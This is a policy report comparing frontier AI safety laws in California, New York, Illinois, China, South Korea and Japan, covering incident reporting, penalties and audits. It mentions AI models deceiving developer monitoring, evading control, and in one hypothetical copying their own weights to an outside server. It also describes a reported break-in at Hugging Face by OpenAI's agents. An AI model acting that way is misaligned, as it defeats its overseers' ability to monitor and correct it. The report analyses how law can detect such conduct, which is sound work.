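California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state law specifically on the safety and transparency of frontier AI. New York and Illinois followed within ten months and copied most of its definitions. All three laws require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. Unlike the EU's AI Act, none of them lets officials order a model off the market. The highest fine under any of the three is $3 million for a single violation.

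The idea behind SB 53 came from a group of researchers whom Newsom asked for advice after he vetoed SB 1047. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) proposed a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers choose their own safety measures and must show others what they are doing. Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047, turned this into a bill. SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that technology industry lobbying weakened SB 53 further before it passed.

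### Whom SB 53 covers, and which disasters

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply to large frontier developers.

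The law addresses "catastrophic risk", which it defines fairly narrowly. According to GovBuddy's copy of the text, *SB 53* (2025), the term means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Deaths and serious injuries count together, so an attack that killed 30 people and seriously injured 21 would be large enough. Even a steep fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

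The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

The condition about human oversight excludes many cases. If criminals closely direct a model that helps them shut down a power grid, the attack fits none of these descriptions, even if it costs billions. The hackers in Anthropic's 2026 misuse report, who used Claude to spy on organisations in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, might have fallen outside the definition for the same reason. The EU's code of practice, by contrast, requires signatories to examine the risk of cyberattacks whether or not a person is directing the model.

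### What a developer must publish

A large developer has to write a safety framework, put it on its website and follow it. The framework must explain how the company:

- uses national and international standards and the best practices of the industry
- sets capability thresholds for catastrophic risk and tests whether a model has crossed them
- chooses safeguards, and reviews them before releasing a model or using it widely in-house
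- brings in outside evaluators
- protects unreleased weights from theft
- recognises and responds to critical safety incidents
- makes sure that its own staff carry all this out
- manages risks from internal use, including a model that gets round oversight
- decides when to update the framework, and when a changed model needs a new report

The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

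Frontier developers must also publish a transparency report by the day they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, say how much outside evaluators were involved, and describe what else they did to follow their frameworks. A system card, the technical document most developers already publish with a model, is enough if it contains all this.

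Under California's SB 53, a company does not need a transparency report for a model it uses only internally. However, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. SB 53 is clearer about internal models than the EU's AI Act, whose application to them is still disputed. But developers only have to summarise whatever assessment they have made, so the summary may say little if the assessment was not thorough.

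Companies may redact parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

### Incidents, whistleblowers and fines

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

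1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

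Most of these require that somebody has already been hurt. Only the fourth can catch a near miss.

SB 53 protects employees who warn the state attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. If an employee shows that giving a warning contributed to their punishment, the company has the heavy burden of proving by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way anyway.

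The protection is narrow, though, because it covers only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces this limit to late amendments. Engineers on other teams can still report illegal conduct under California's general whistleblower law, but they have much weaker protection if they report a dangerous model when no one has broken the law.

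Under SB 53, only California's attorney general can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. That is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold for "large" developers. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a start-up with less revenue must publish transparency reports and report incidents but faces no fine under SB 53 if it doesn't.

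### What New York and Illinois added

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act before California passed SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators would rewrite it. She complained that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended version, which she signed on March 27, 2026, takes most of its text from SB 53. The amendments dropped third-party audits and whistleblower protection and lowered the fines, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

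Illinois restored an audit requirement in its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The House passed the act 110 to 0 and the Senate passed it 52 to 5, MeriTalk reported, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (AI Safety Measures Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties only for developers with over $500 million in revenue | Same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York; exempts academic research at the state's universities | Same as California |
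| Published documents | Safety framework and transparency reports | Same | Same, with risk summaries in machine-readable form |
| Registration | None | Disclosure statement every two years, plus a share of the regulator's costs | Disclosure statement every year, plus a share of the regulator's costs |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
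| Independent auditor | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower clause | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit January 1, 2028 |

New York's main contribution is a regulator, a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers (New York State Senate, 2026). Large developers pay the office's running costs. The office can write further rules on reporting and publication without new legislation. California's Office of Emergency Services, which ordinarily responds to disasters, has no comparable power.

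A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement that names its main owners and contacts. The company only has to file the statement and pay its share. It doesn't have to wait for approval of its model, as it would under a licensing system. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, on top of the unpaid share and any other fine.

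The audit in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is the more ambitious addition. The auditor must have experience with specialists in frontier-model safety and has access to the unredacted documents. It cannot have a financial interest in the developer or be paid based on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

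The auditor examines whether the company complied with its own framework. Suppose the framework allows release as long as a model completes fewer than 8 of 10 simulated break-ins. The auditor can check that the company ran the test, that the model completed 7, and that the staff responsible had the authority to stop the release. But the law doesn't require the auditor to judge whether 8 was a sensible limit.

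### Stolen weights on a Monday

Harrow, the invented company from the example of the EU's rules, would have no duties under these state laws for Harrow 2, which used 5 × 10^25 operations. Suppose its next model, Harrow 3, used 2 × 10^26 operations and is on sale across the United States. At 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, when all three incident rules are in force, Harrow's security team discovers that someone has copied the model's weights.

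If nobody has been hurt, none of the three state AI laws requires Harrow to report the theft. Under each law, a theft of weights is a critical safety incident only when it "results in death or bodily injury". Data-breach laws or contracts might still require Harrow to notify others. A company that has signed the EU's code of practice must report a theft of weights within five days, even if nobody is hurt. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours.

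Now suppose the team learns at the same time that the thieves used Harrow 3 to attack a hospital, and that a patient was injured as a result. The theft has become reportable everywhere:

| State | Who must be told | By when |
|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services | Tuesday, March 16 |
| New York | The AI office in the Department of Financial Services | 9 a.m. on Thursday, March 4 |
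| Illinois | The state's emergency management agency and the attorney general | 9 a.m. on Thursday, March 4 |

If the attack is still going on and more patients are in danger, Harrow must also alert an appropriate authority, such as the police where the hospital is, by 9 a.m. on Tuesday. Read literally, this 24-hour rule applies only once an event is already a critical safety incident, so a theft that endangers patients but has not yet injured anyone would not trigger it.

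Harrow would probably also have to file a report if Harrow 3 deceived the company's monitoring to copy its own weights to an outside server. The fourth kind of incident doesn't require an injury, but it must happen outside a test for deception and show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

California's legislators could have written the reporting rule on theft more broadly, as they did in SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers, where a theft of model weights counts if it causes property damage. That definition helps decide which employees are protected but does not widen the company's duty to report. It is hard to see a reason for the difference. A theft is most worth reporting before anyone has used the model, while the authorities can still warn likely targets.

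### The first year of SB 53

California officials decided that the best-known incident of 2026, the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law's loss-of-control category requires a death or injury, and none is known to have followed. The deception category could arguably apply, because the agents were taking a hacking test rather than one designed to provoke deception. But that would still require showing that the agents had deceived OpenAI itself and that this demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed the original bill.

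California's first summary of critical safety incidents is due on January 1, 2027, according to *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, a state page that tracks reports agencies owe the legislature. The page lists no summaries as filed, and the first will be anonymised. Individual incident reports and the summaries about internal use are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders cannot tell how many the state has received. New York's first summary is due in January 2028 and Illinois's a year later.

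No fines under California's SB 53 have been made public, and New York and Illinois cannot impose any under their laws before 2027. The first public accusation of a violation came in February 2026 from the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies. It alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework called for. OpenAI disagreed, saying the framework required those safeguards only for models that can also work on their own for long periods. Such disputes are difficult for an attorney general, who would have to persuade a court that the company had misread its own framework.

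### The case for "trust but verify"

In *Trust but Verify*, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment and twelve co-writers, among them Ziosi (2026), give the fullest defence of SB 53's approach. They start from the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe, and propose legislating early to obtain information.

The argument is that developers hold most of the technical expertise, so the state lets them design their own risk management in return for disclosing what they do and the evidence behind it. Officials, outside evaluators and employees can then check the claims. Legislators learn which practices work and which incidents occur, and can use this record when they later write stricter rules. Singer, Ziosi and their co-writers call SB 53 a "critical first step" and say that more should follow.

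Support for transparency laws crosses the usual political lines. The American Enterprise Institute generally favours free markets, but its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

One objection is that companies write the standards they are judged by, as they do under the EU's code. SB 53 requires a threshold for catastrophic risk but does not specify where it should be, so a company that promises little can comply easily. Publication does let customers, journalists and rival companies see who has promised little, and the 30-day rule makes a retreat visible. But several companies weakened their pause pledges in public and released their next models anyway, so someone other than the companies has to strengthen the weak standards that disclosure reveals.

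The other objection is that the state cannot verify much. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports, but gives it no power to enter a laboratory, test a model or demand the data behind a summary. The office relies on companies to report incidents or employees to speak up. The attorney general can investigate only after suspecting a violation. Lack of expertise is less of an obstacle than it was, since Michael Chen, one of the Carnegie co-writers, has joined the office, but the state competes with AI companies for the few people who understand these rules best. Another co-writer, Tino Cuéllar, has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised the group, has joined OpenAI.

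The Hugging Face case is the hardest test for "trust but verify", a theory that depends on disclosure producing evidence. The evidence in this case came from Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's later account. SB 53 created a reporting channel to produce such evidence, but the law did not require a report here. However, the failure lies in how the law defines an incident, which a legislature can fix by requiring reports of stolen weights and model escapes whether or not anyone is hurt. Singer, Ziosi and their co-writers themselves say California must ensure that the government hears enough about serious incidents.

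California has begun to rely less on trusting AI developers. In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new AI safety plans. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of the bill he vetoed. He had recently signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent bodies that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors.

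The resulting recommendations appeared on November 18. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would write baseline standards for all AI developers and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more kinds of incidents and have a verified way to shut down a model, which the state could order them to use in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successor without human input.

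In theory, these proposals answer both objections, but they are still only recommendations. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor and the legislature will decide whether to adopt them. The proposals also go well beyond disclosure, and to carry them out a state agency would need many more people who can judge whether a frontier model is safe.

### Who should make the rules

Congress could override these state laws, which is called preemption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state laws on AI. Senators tried to save it by tying it to federal broadband money and then by shortening it to five years, but on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. Many Republicans who wanted lighter rules for AI did not want to cancel their own states' laws on children's safety or on the imitation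 of musicians' voices.

President Trump then acted without Congress. On December 11, 2025, he signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome state laws and withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the task force has to convince judges that a law is unconstitutional or conflicts with federal law. Hochul still signed New York's RAISE Act days later, as the National Law Review notes.

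In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress pass a national law overriding state laws that unduly burden AI and barring states from regulating the development of models. States would keep general powers, such as protecting children and punishing fraud, and could decide how their own agencies use AI. Congress had not passed such a law by mid-November, when Newsom published his proposals, and SB 53 was still in force.

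The best argument for preemption is that a frontier model is a national product. A company trains one model and sells it everywhere, so the strictest large state effectively sets the rules for the rest. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026). No developer can give that up, and voters in Texas or Ohio have no say in what California requires. Biological weapons and foreign hackers are also national security matters, and the federal government has intelligence on them that no state has. Companies add that each new state brings another set of forms and deadlines. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork".

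The states' best argument against preemption is that, without a federal standard, it would leave the country with only voluntary promises from developers. Since January 2025, no federal rule has required developers to report on frontier models. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois law in the state House, compared it in the Daily Herald to the safeguards that governments built around cars, electricity and air travel. State laws also let Congress see how a rule works before adopting it nationally.

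These three laws are similar enough that the complaint about a patchwork is weak. They share their definitions almost word for word, and a company that writes one framework and reports every incident within 72 hours meets most of the requirements of all three. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the result as a de facto national standard. California and New York may accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting, and Illinois will do the same if the federal rule also requires independent audits.

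The task force would face difficulties in court too. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although most of the affected farms were in other states. A law is not unconstitutional just because it changes how companies in other states do business. New York's RAISE Act is a little safer from the interstate commerce argument because it covers only models with a connection to the state. The task force may have a better argument on free speech, since these laws compel companies to publish their views on risk, and Trump's order singles out state laws that force disclosures in violation of the First Amendment.

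The case for preemption would strengthen if California enacted its November recommendations. Developers can easily publish one document for three states, but they cannot train a single model to meet conflicting safety standards. An emergency shutdown ordered by California could also cut off access to a model for hospitals and businesses in the other 49 states. A national authority should make such decisions, provided that one exists and has the power to do so.

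## China, South Korea and Japan: promotion and safety in the same laws, 2023 to 2026

China, South Korea and Japan put industrial policy and risk rules in the same laws. China's 2023 rules on generative AI encourage domestic chips and shared training data, in keeping with its 2017 plan to lead the world in AI. They also require companies to pass a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the public. South Korea's AI Basic Act supports data centres and research and sets requirements for the largest models. Japan's 2025 law, which has "promotion" in its name, so far carries no penalties.

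The three countries have very different powers to enforce their safety rules. Chinese officials can keep a service off the market, South Korea can fine a company about $20,000, and Japan can investigate and give advice. In November 2026, Japan's government was drafting stronger measures.

### China's test before launch

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services with six other agencies in July 2023. The measures took effect that August and cover services offered to the public in China. Research and in-house use are exempt. Public services that can shape opinion or mobilise people need a security assessment and a filing with the CAC. In practice, this includes nearly every general chatbot.

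A company starts by assessing itself. In February 2024 TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, published a technical document that explains how. It lists 31 risks: eight kinds of content that violate "core socialist values", such as inciting subversion or separatism; nine kinds of discrimination; five commercial wrongs, such as copying protected work; seven violations of personal rights, such as privacy; and two kinds of unreliable answers in specialised services. The company then has to:

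- read at least 4,000 random samples of its training data, of which at least 96% must be acceptable
- write at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, and give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of 1,000
- refuse at least 95% of questions that a model should not answer
- refuse no more than 5% of harmless questions on sensitive subjects, so that it cannot pass by refusing everything

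The company sends the results, its test questions and its list of blocked keywords to the CAC's provincial office. Officials there put their own questions to the model and can ask for changes before they forward the file to Beijing. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the process. An app built on a model already on file needs only a simpler local registration.

This filing requirement works much like licensing, because a company that launches without filing risks an order to suspend its service. Neither the EU nor California requires an official to approve a model before its public release.

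The test is a poor guide to systemic risk, however. If Harrow, the invented company from the earlier examples, submits Harrow 3 and the model gives acceptable answers to 930 of 1,000 questions, it passes, but the result does not show whether it can break into a hospital network. Instructions for making a nerve agent could count as content that promotes terrorism, but in the score that answer counts the same as an insult to people from a particular region. The score also does not measure how much real help the model could give a trained chemist.

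### What binds in China and what advises

China has addressed severe AI risks mainly through non-binding guidance. TC260 published the first AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. Version 2.0, published a year later, gave more attention to loss of control, models that spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the dangers of open-source models. It also proposed grading risks by a system's purpose, capability and scale of use. The framework sets no compliance deadline or penalties for companies.

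China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 1, 2026, is binding, but its new article on AI is addressed to the state. It commits the state to support research on algorithms, build up training data and computing power, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article gives agencies a firmer basis for writing rules later, but it does not require developers to test their models.

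| Document | Legal force | Treatment of severe risks |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures, 2023 | Binding | Only as forbidden content |
| TC260's security requirements, 2024 | Recommended, but companies follow them to get through the filing | Only as forbidden content |
| Labelling rules for AI-generated content, September 2025 | Binding | None |
| Governance Framework 2.0, September 2025 | Advisory | Weapons, loss of control, open-source models |
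| Cybersecurity Law amendment, January 2026 | Binding, but addressed to the state | Risk monitoring in general |

Later measures have mostly kept to this pattern. Mills (2026), in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, reports that the CAC published version 3.0 of the framework in September 2026 and extended it to AI agents and open-source models. Mills treats the new version as mandatory, which would be a large change, since the first two were advisory. But the same article reports that the CAC sanctioned the apps Jianying and Jimeng AI for breaking labelling rules, which suggests that the framework may still be advisory. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) also attributes the year's stricter enforcement to labelling and to rules for particular sectors.

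China had nearly 200 key technical standards for AI in August, according to a vice minister cited in Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026), though it is unclear from this total how many are compulsory or deal with severe risks. When Chinese authorities began building a safety benchmark for AI models in July, the concerns included leaked data and invented facts (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*).

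Courts may eventually give the advice some force, though only after someone has been harmed. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, explains that the Supreme People's Court applies fault-based liability to generative AI software, so a victim has to show both that harm occurred and that the provider was at fault. According to the court's official commentary, developers and providers owe more care relative to the user when a system is more autonomous. A judge could well use the governance framework as a standard of care, and a company that had ignored its published warning about loss of control would then be in a weak position.

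### South Korea's threshold and the models above it

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on January 22, 2026. Most of the act concerns labels on AI-generated content and "high-impact" uses such as hiring, lending and medical care, a category similar to the EU's high-risk one, but Article 32 deals with the most capable models.

The government's enforcement decree sets the compute threshold at 10^26 operations, the same as California's. To be covered, a model must also use the most advanced technology and pose a risk of broad and serious effects on people's lives, safety or basic rights. A company whose model meets all three conditions must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, run a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

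When the act took effect, the ministry said that no model in South Korea or abroad met the conditions, so Article 32 initially applied to no models. Harrow 2, at 5 × 10^25 operations, would be exempt on compute alone. Harrow 3, at 2 × 10^26, would meet the compute threshold but would still be exempt if the ministry decided that it did not meet the other conditions. The compute threshold alone also excludes most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

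The maximum fine is 30 million won. It applies to a company that fails to tell users they are dealing with AI, fails to appoint a required representative in South Korea, or disobeys an order from the ministry. A company that neglects its duties under Article 32 can therefore be fined only after the ministry has investigated and ordered it to stop or correct the violation, and the company has disobeyed. For at least the first year, the ministry is also refraining from both fines and investigations, except in serious cases such as a death.

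*AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* (심, 2026) reports that Amazon Web Services, the cloud company, called South Korea's act a reference for regulators elsewhere. It describes the act's first year as one of guidance over punishment. As a large supplier of AI services, Amazon Web Services has an obvious interest in praising a lenient regulator, but a year of guidance is reasonable for a law whose details are still unsettled. Through 2026 and into 2027, the ministry is writing the notices and safety guidelines that give the act its substance, according to *For the Future of AI Governance, Look to Asia* (Haggard and McKinney, 2026), by a former US diplomat in Seoul and a colleague at ADEN, a network for diplomacy on AI.

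Companies complain that they still cannot tell which obligations apply to whom. In November Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at the firm Bae, Kim & Lee, criticised the act for leaving this unclear and for lacking procedures to assign blame and compensate victims when an AI system causes an accident while acting on its own (김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). The lack of procedures matters for frontier models because one of their main uses is now as agents that act for hours without supervision.

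The presidential council on AI strategy decided on November 6 to amend the Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). The exception is defence and national security, which the act does not cover and which will get separate legislation.

Korean politicians give promotion more attention than safety. Ha Jung-woo, the council's standing vice chairman, warned in August that the United States could again restrict exports of its best models, as it did with Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June, and that South Korea therefore had to keep building its own (Nam (2026), in *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). The science ministry supports that effort through a national project to develop Korean foundation models. If one of those models crosses the threshold, the ministry will have to judge the safety of a model it helped fund.

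### Japan's law without penalties

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on May 28, 2025, and it was fully in force by September 1 (Cabinet Office, Government of Japan, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（ＡＩ法）*). The government said the law was needed because Japan lagged in developing and using AI and many of its people were anxious about the risks. An official study group had recommended combining existing laws with voluntary guidelines, while the state gathered information and gave advice (AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会, February 2025).

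The law set up an AI Strategy Headquarters, led by the prime minister and including every cabinet minister, to write a national plan. Its main tool for dealing with companies is Article 16, under which the government collects information on AI, analyses cases in which improper use has violated people's rights, and responds with guidance, advice and information. Article 7 asks businesses that use AI to cooperate. Neither article carries a penalty, as 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026) explains.

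Japan's government says it may publicly name a company in a serious case. This can influence a Japanese bank or retailer that depends on its reputation and its relations with ministries, but it has less effect on a foreign developer with few staff in Japan. When a company refuses to answer questions, officials can ask again, publicise the problem, or look for a violation of another law, such as the personal data law.

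A government working group acknowledged in November 2026 that not every company had cooperated with inquiries under Article 16, according to 日本時事新聞. It named neither the companies nor the inquiries. At the group's first meeting, a member pointed out that Article 16's provision on analysing cases assumes that someone's rights have already been violated, so it is unclear whether officials can demand a report when harm is only likely.

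Testing has grown faster than legal authority. Japan's AI Safety Institute now evaluates frontier models, according to Haggard and McKinney. In December 2025 a committee of the governing Liberal Democratic Party proposed that developers around the world commission tests from the institute before releasing frontier models, with Britain's institute as the benchmark (自由民主党's *ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュート（ＡＩＳＩ）の機能強化に係る緊急提言* (2025)). The proposal relied on developers agreeing to it.

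### Japan drafts orders and penalties

Japan's government changed its position within months because of new models that can find and exploit software flaws. In June 2026 it published a revised version of its six-month-old national plan. The revision highlighted AI-assisted cyberattacks, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind (Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*). A working group of seven academics, lawyers and business representatives began reviewing the law on October 28.

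Its outline of November 18 still rejects regulating AI development or use as such. It would cover providers of AI capable of playing a central part in serious harm, either through misuse in cyberattacks or in terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, or because the AI behaves unexpectedly. These providers would have to:

- take measures to keep their AI safe from those risks
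- report serious harm when it happens
- answer the government's requests for information
- obey orders that the government may issue if a recommendation fails

If Harrow sold Harrow 3 in Japan without adequate safeguards, the government would ask for a report, recommend safeguards and then order them. It would penalize Harrow only for withholding the report or defying the order. This sequence, which is close to South Korea's, gives a company time to correct an honest mistake, but it suits slow problems better than fast ones such as the Hugging Face break-in. Members of the working group had raised emergency orders and direct penalties as options at their first meeting.

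The reporting duty, like the one in California's law, begins only after serious harm has occurred, so it does not cover near misses. Officials could demand information about a near miss, but only if they had already heard of it.

Six companies gave the working group their views. Anthropic's Japanese arm called voluntary efforts insufficient. It supported reports of serious incidents and a risk report every six months, but only from developers of the most advanced models. It also wanted countries to accept each other's evaluations, so that a company could test and report once. Google opposed any duty that applies before release, and wanted incident reports only where serious damage had occurred in Japan. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, feared that rules the state could not enforce abroad would burden only domestic companies. The outline meets several of the companies' requests, including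 protection for trade secrets and alignment with foreign rules. It leaves open how capable a model must be to fall under the law. One member of the working group wanted covered models to be defined by capability as well as training compute.

On November 27 the government's strategy panel outlined a bill along these lines. Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) reports that it would require providers of advanced AI services to take measures against cyberattacks, apparently with OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. IT之家's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), relaying the Kyodo news agency, lists AI that escapes control among the threats that prompted the bill. Faisal's *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (2026) puts the proposed maximum penalties at a fine of 100 million yen (about $628,000) and a year in prison, and says companies whose safety measures look inadequate would face on-site inspections.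 The working group's outline nine days earlier had contained no amounts, and the government had not yet submitted the bill to parliament, so the figures may change.

Japan also continues to promote AI. Another government council has begun looking for regulations that hinder the use of AI and self-driving vehicles, and aims to recommend changes around May 2027 (News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI*). An update to Japan's voluntary guidelines for AI businesses, due in March 2027, will cover how to limit an AI agent's permissions and stop it when it misbehaves (日本時事新聞's *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版 AIエージェントの権限や停止の対策を体系化* (2026)).

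### Who tests, who can stop a model, and who reaches foreign developers

| | China | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The company, then officials, before public launch | The company, which reports its results to the ministry | The safety institute, if developers cooperate |
| What the tests cover | Mostly forbidden content | Safety risks of models above the threshold | Frontier models' safety, with no legal minimum |
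| Who can stop a model | The CAC, by refusing a filing or suspending a service | The ministry can order a company to end a violation | Nobody under the current law; the draft would add orders |
| Penalty for refusing | Suspension, and fines under other laws | Up to 30 million won | None; the draft would add penalties |
| Foreign developers | They must file like local ones, or the state can block them | Large ones must appoint a domestic agent | The government asks for cooperation; the draft would cover services with a certain level of use in Japan |

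China has by far the most power over foreign companies because it can block their services at the network level. The drawback is that people in China cannot officially use ChatGPT or Claude. South Korea has a weaker measure, which requires some foreign companies to appoint a domestic agent. A company needs one if it had more than 1 trillion won in total revenue in the previous year, more than 10 billion won from AI services, or an average of a million daily users in South Korea. The agent gives the ministry a local contact, but if the company ignores the ministry's letters, the ministry can only impose a fine too small to matter much to a frontier developer.

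All of these tools work best on a company that runs a service. The Japanese working group discussed what to do about an open-weight model whose developer nobody can identify, but did not settle the question. China's filing rule partly addresses this problem because it applies to whoever offers the service, including a company that built it on another developer's published model. The rule does not cover a person who runs the model on their own computer.

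Haggard and McKinney expect South Korea and Japan to make the most consequential decisions on AI governance for at least 18 months from August 2026, while the United States relies on voluntary measures and Europe waits for its high-risk rules. They note that Korean firms make most of the high-bandwidth memory used to train frontier models, and that Japanese firms dominate silicon wafers. They also argue that South Korea's rules reach every frontier developer, since all of them serve Korean users. That is true of the labelling duties, but the safety duties covered no model when the act took effect. Neither country's law makes the supply of memory or wafers depend on a developer's safety record. Their case looks stronger for Japan. If parliament passes the November draft, a major market will have an enforceable duty aimed at the largest dangers.

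### Gaps across 24 countries

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), published in November 2026, includes all three countries in its comparison. Qiao Qian of Renmin University, Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge lead the AI safety programme of the World Internet Conference, a China-based organisation. Contributors came from Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, the British Standards Institution and the French non-profit SaferAI, as well as from MiniMax, a Chinese developer that had broken its Seoul promise.

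The team searched public records up to August 31, 2026 for 130 yes-or-no facts about each country, such as whether it has an official channel for reporting AI incidents. It combined them into 22 indicators, each graded from S (the best) to D, and counted an S or A as a "relatively stable" arrangement.

| Arrangement | Share of the 24 countries with a stable one |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two thirds |
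| Watching for signs of risk | About two thirds |
| Responding to incidents and learning from them | About 40% |
| Red-teaming and safety audits | Under 40% |
| Limiting agents' permissions and tracing their actions | About a third |
| Warning other countries and holding joint exercises | Under 30% |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | About a quarter |
| Reducing risks and controlling deployment | About a fifth |

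Countries are much better at writing standards than at learning that something has gone wrong or stopping it.

The grades have limits. Qiao and colleagues give no overall score for any country, and they warn that an arrangement may exist even if there is no public record of it. A good grade may also have little to do with frontier risks. For example, a country can earn an A on laws and policies with a labelling rule and an investigation of one AI product, but neither shows whether it is ready for a biological weapon or a model that escapes control.

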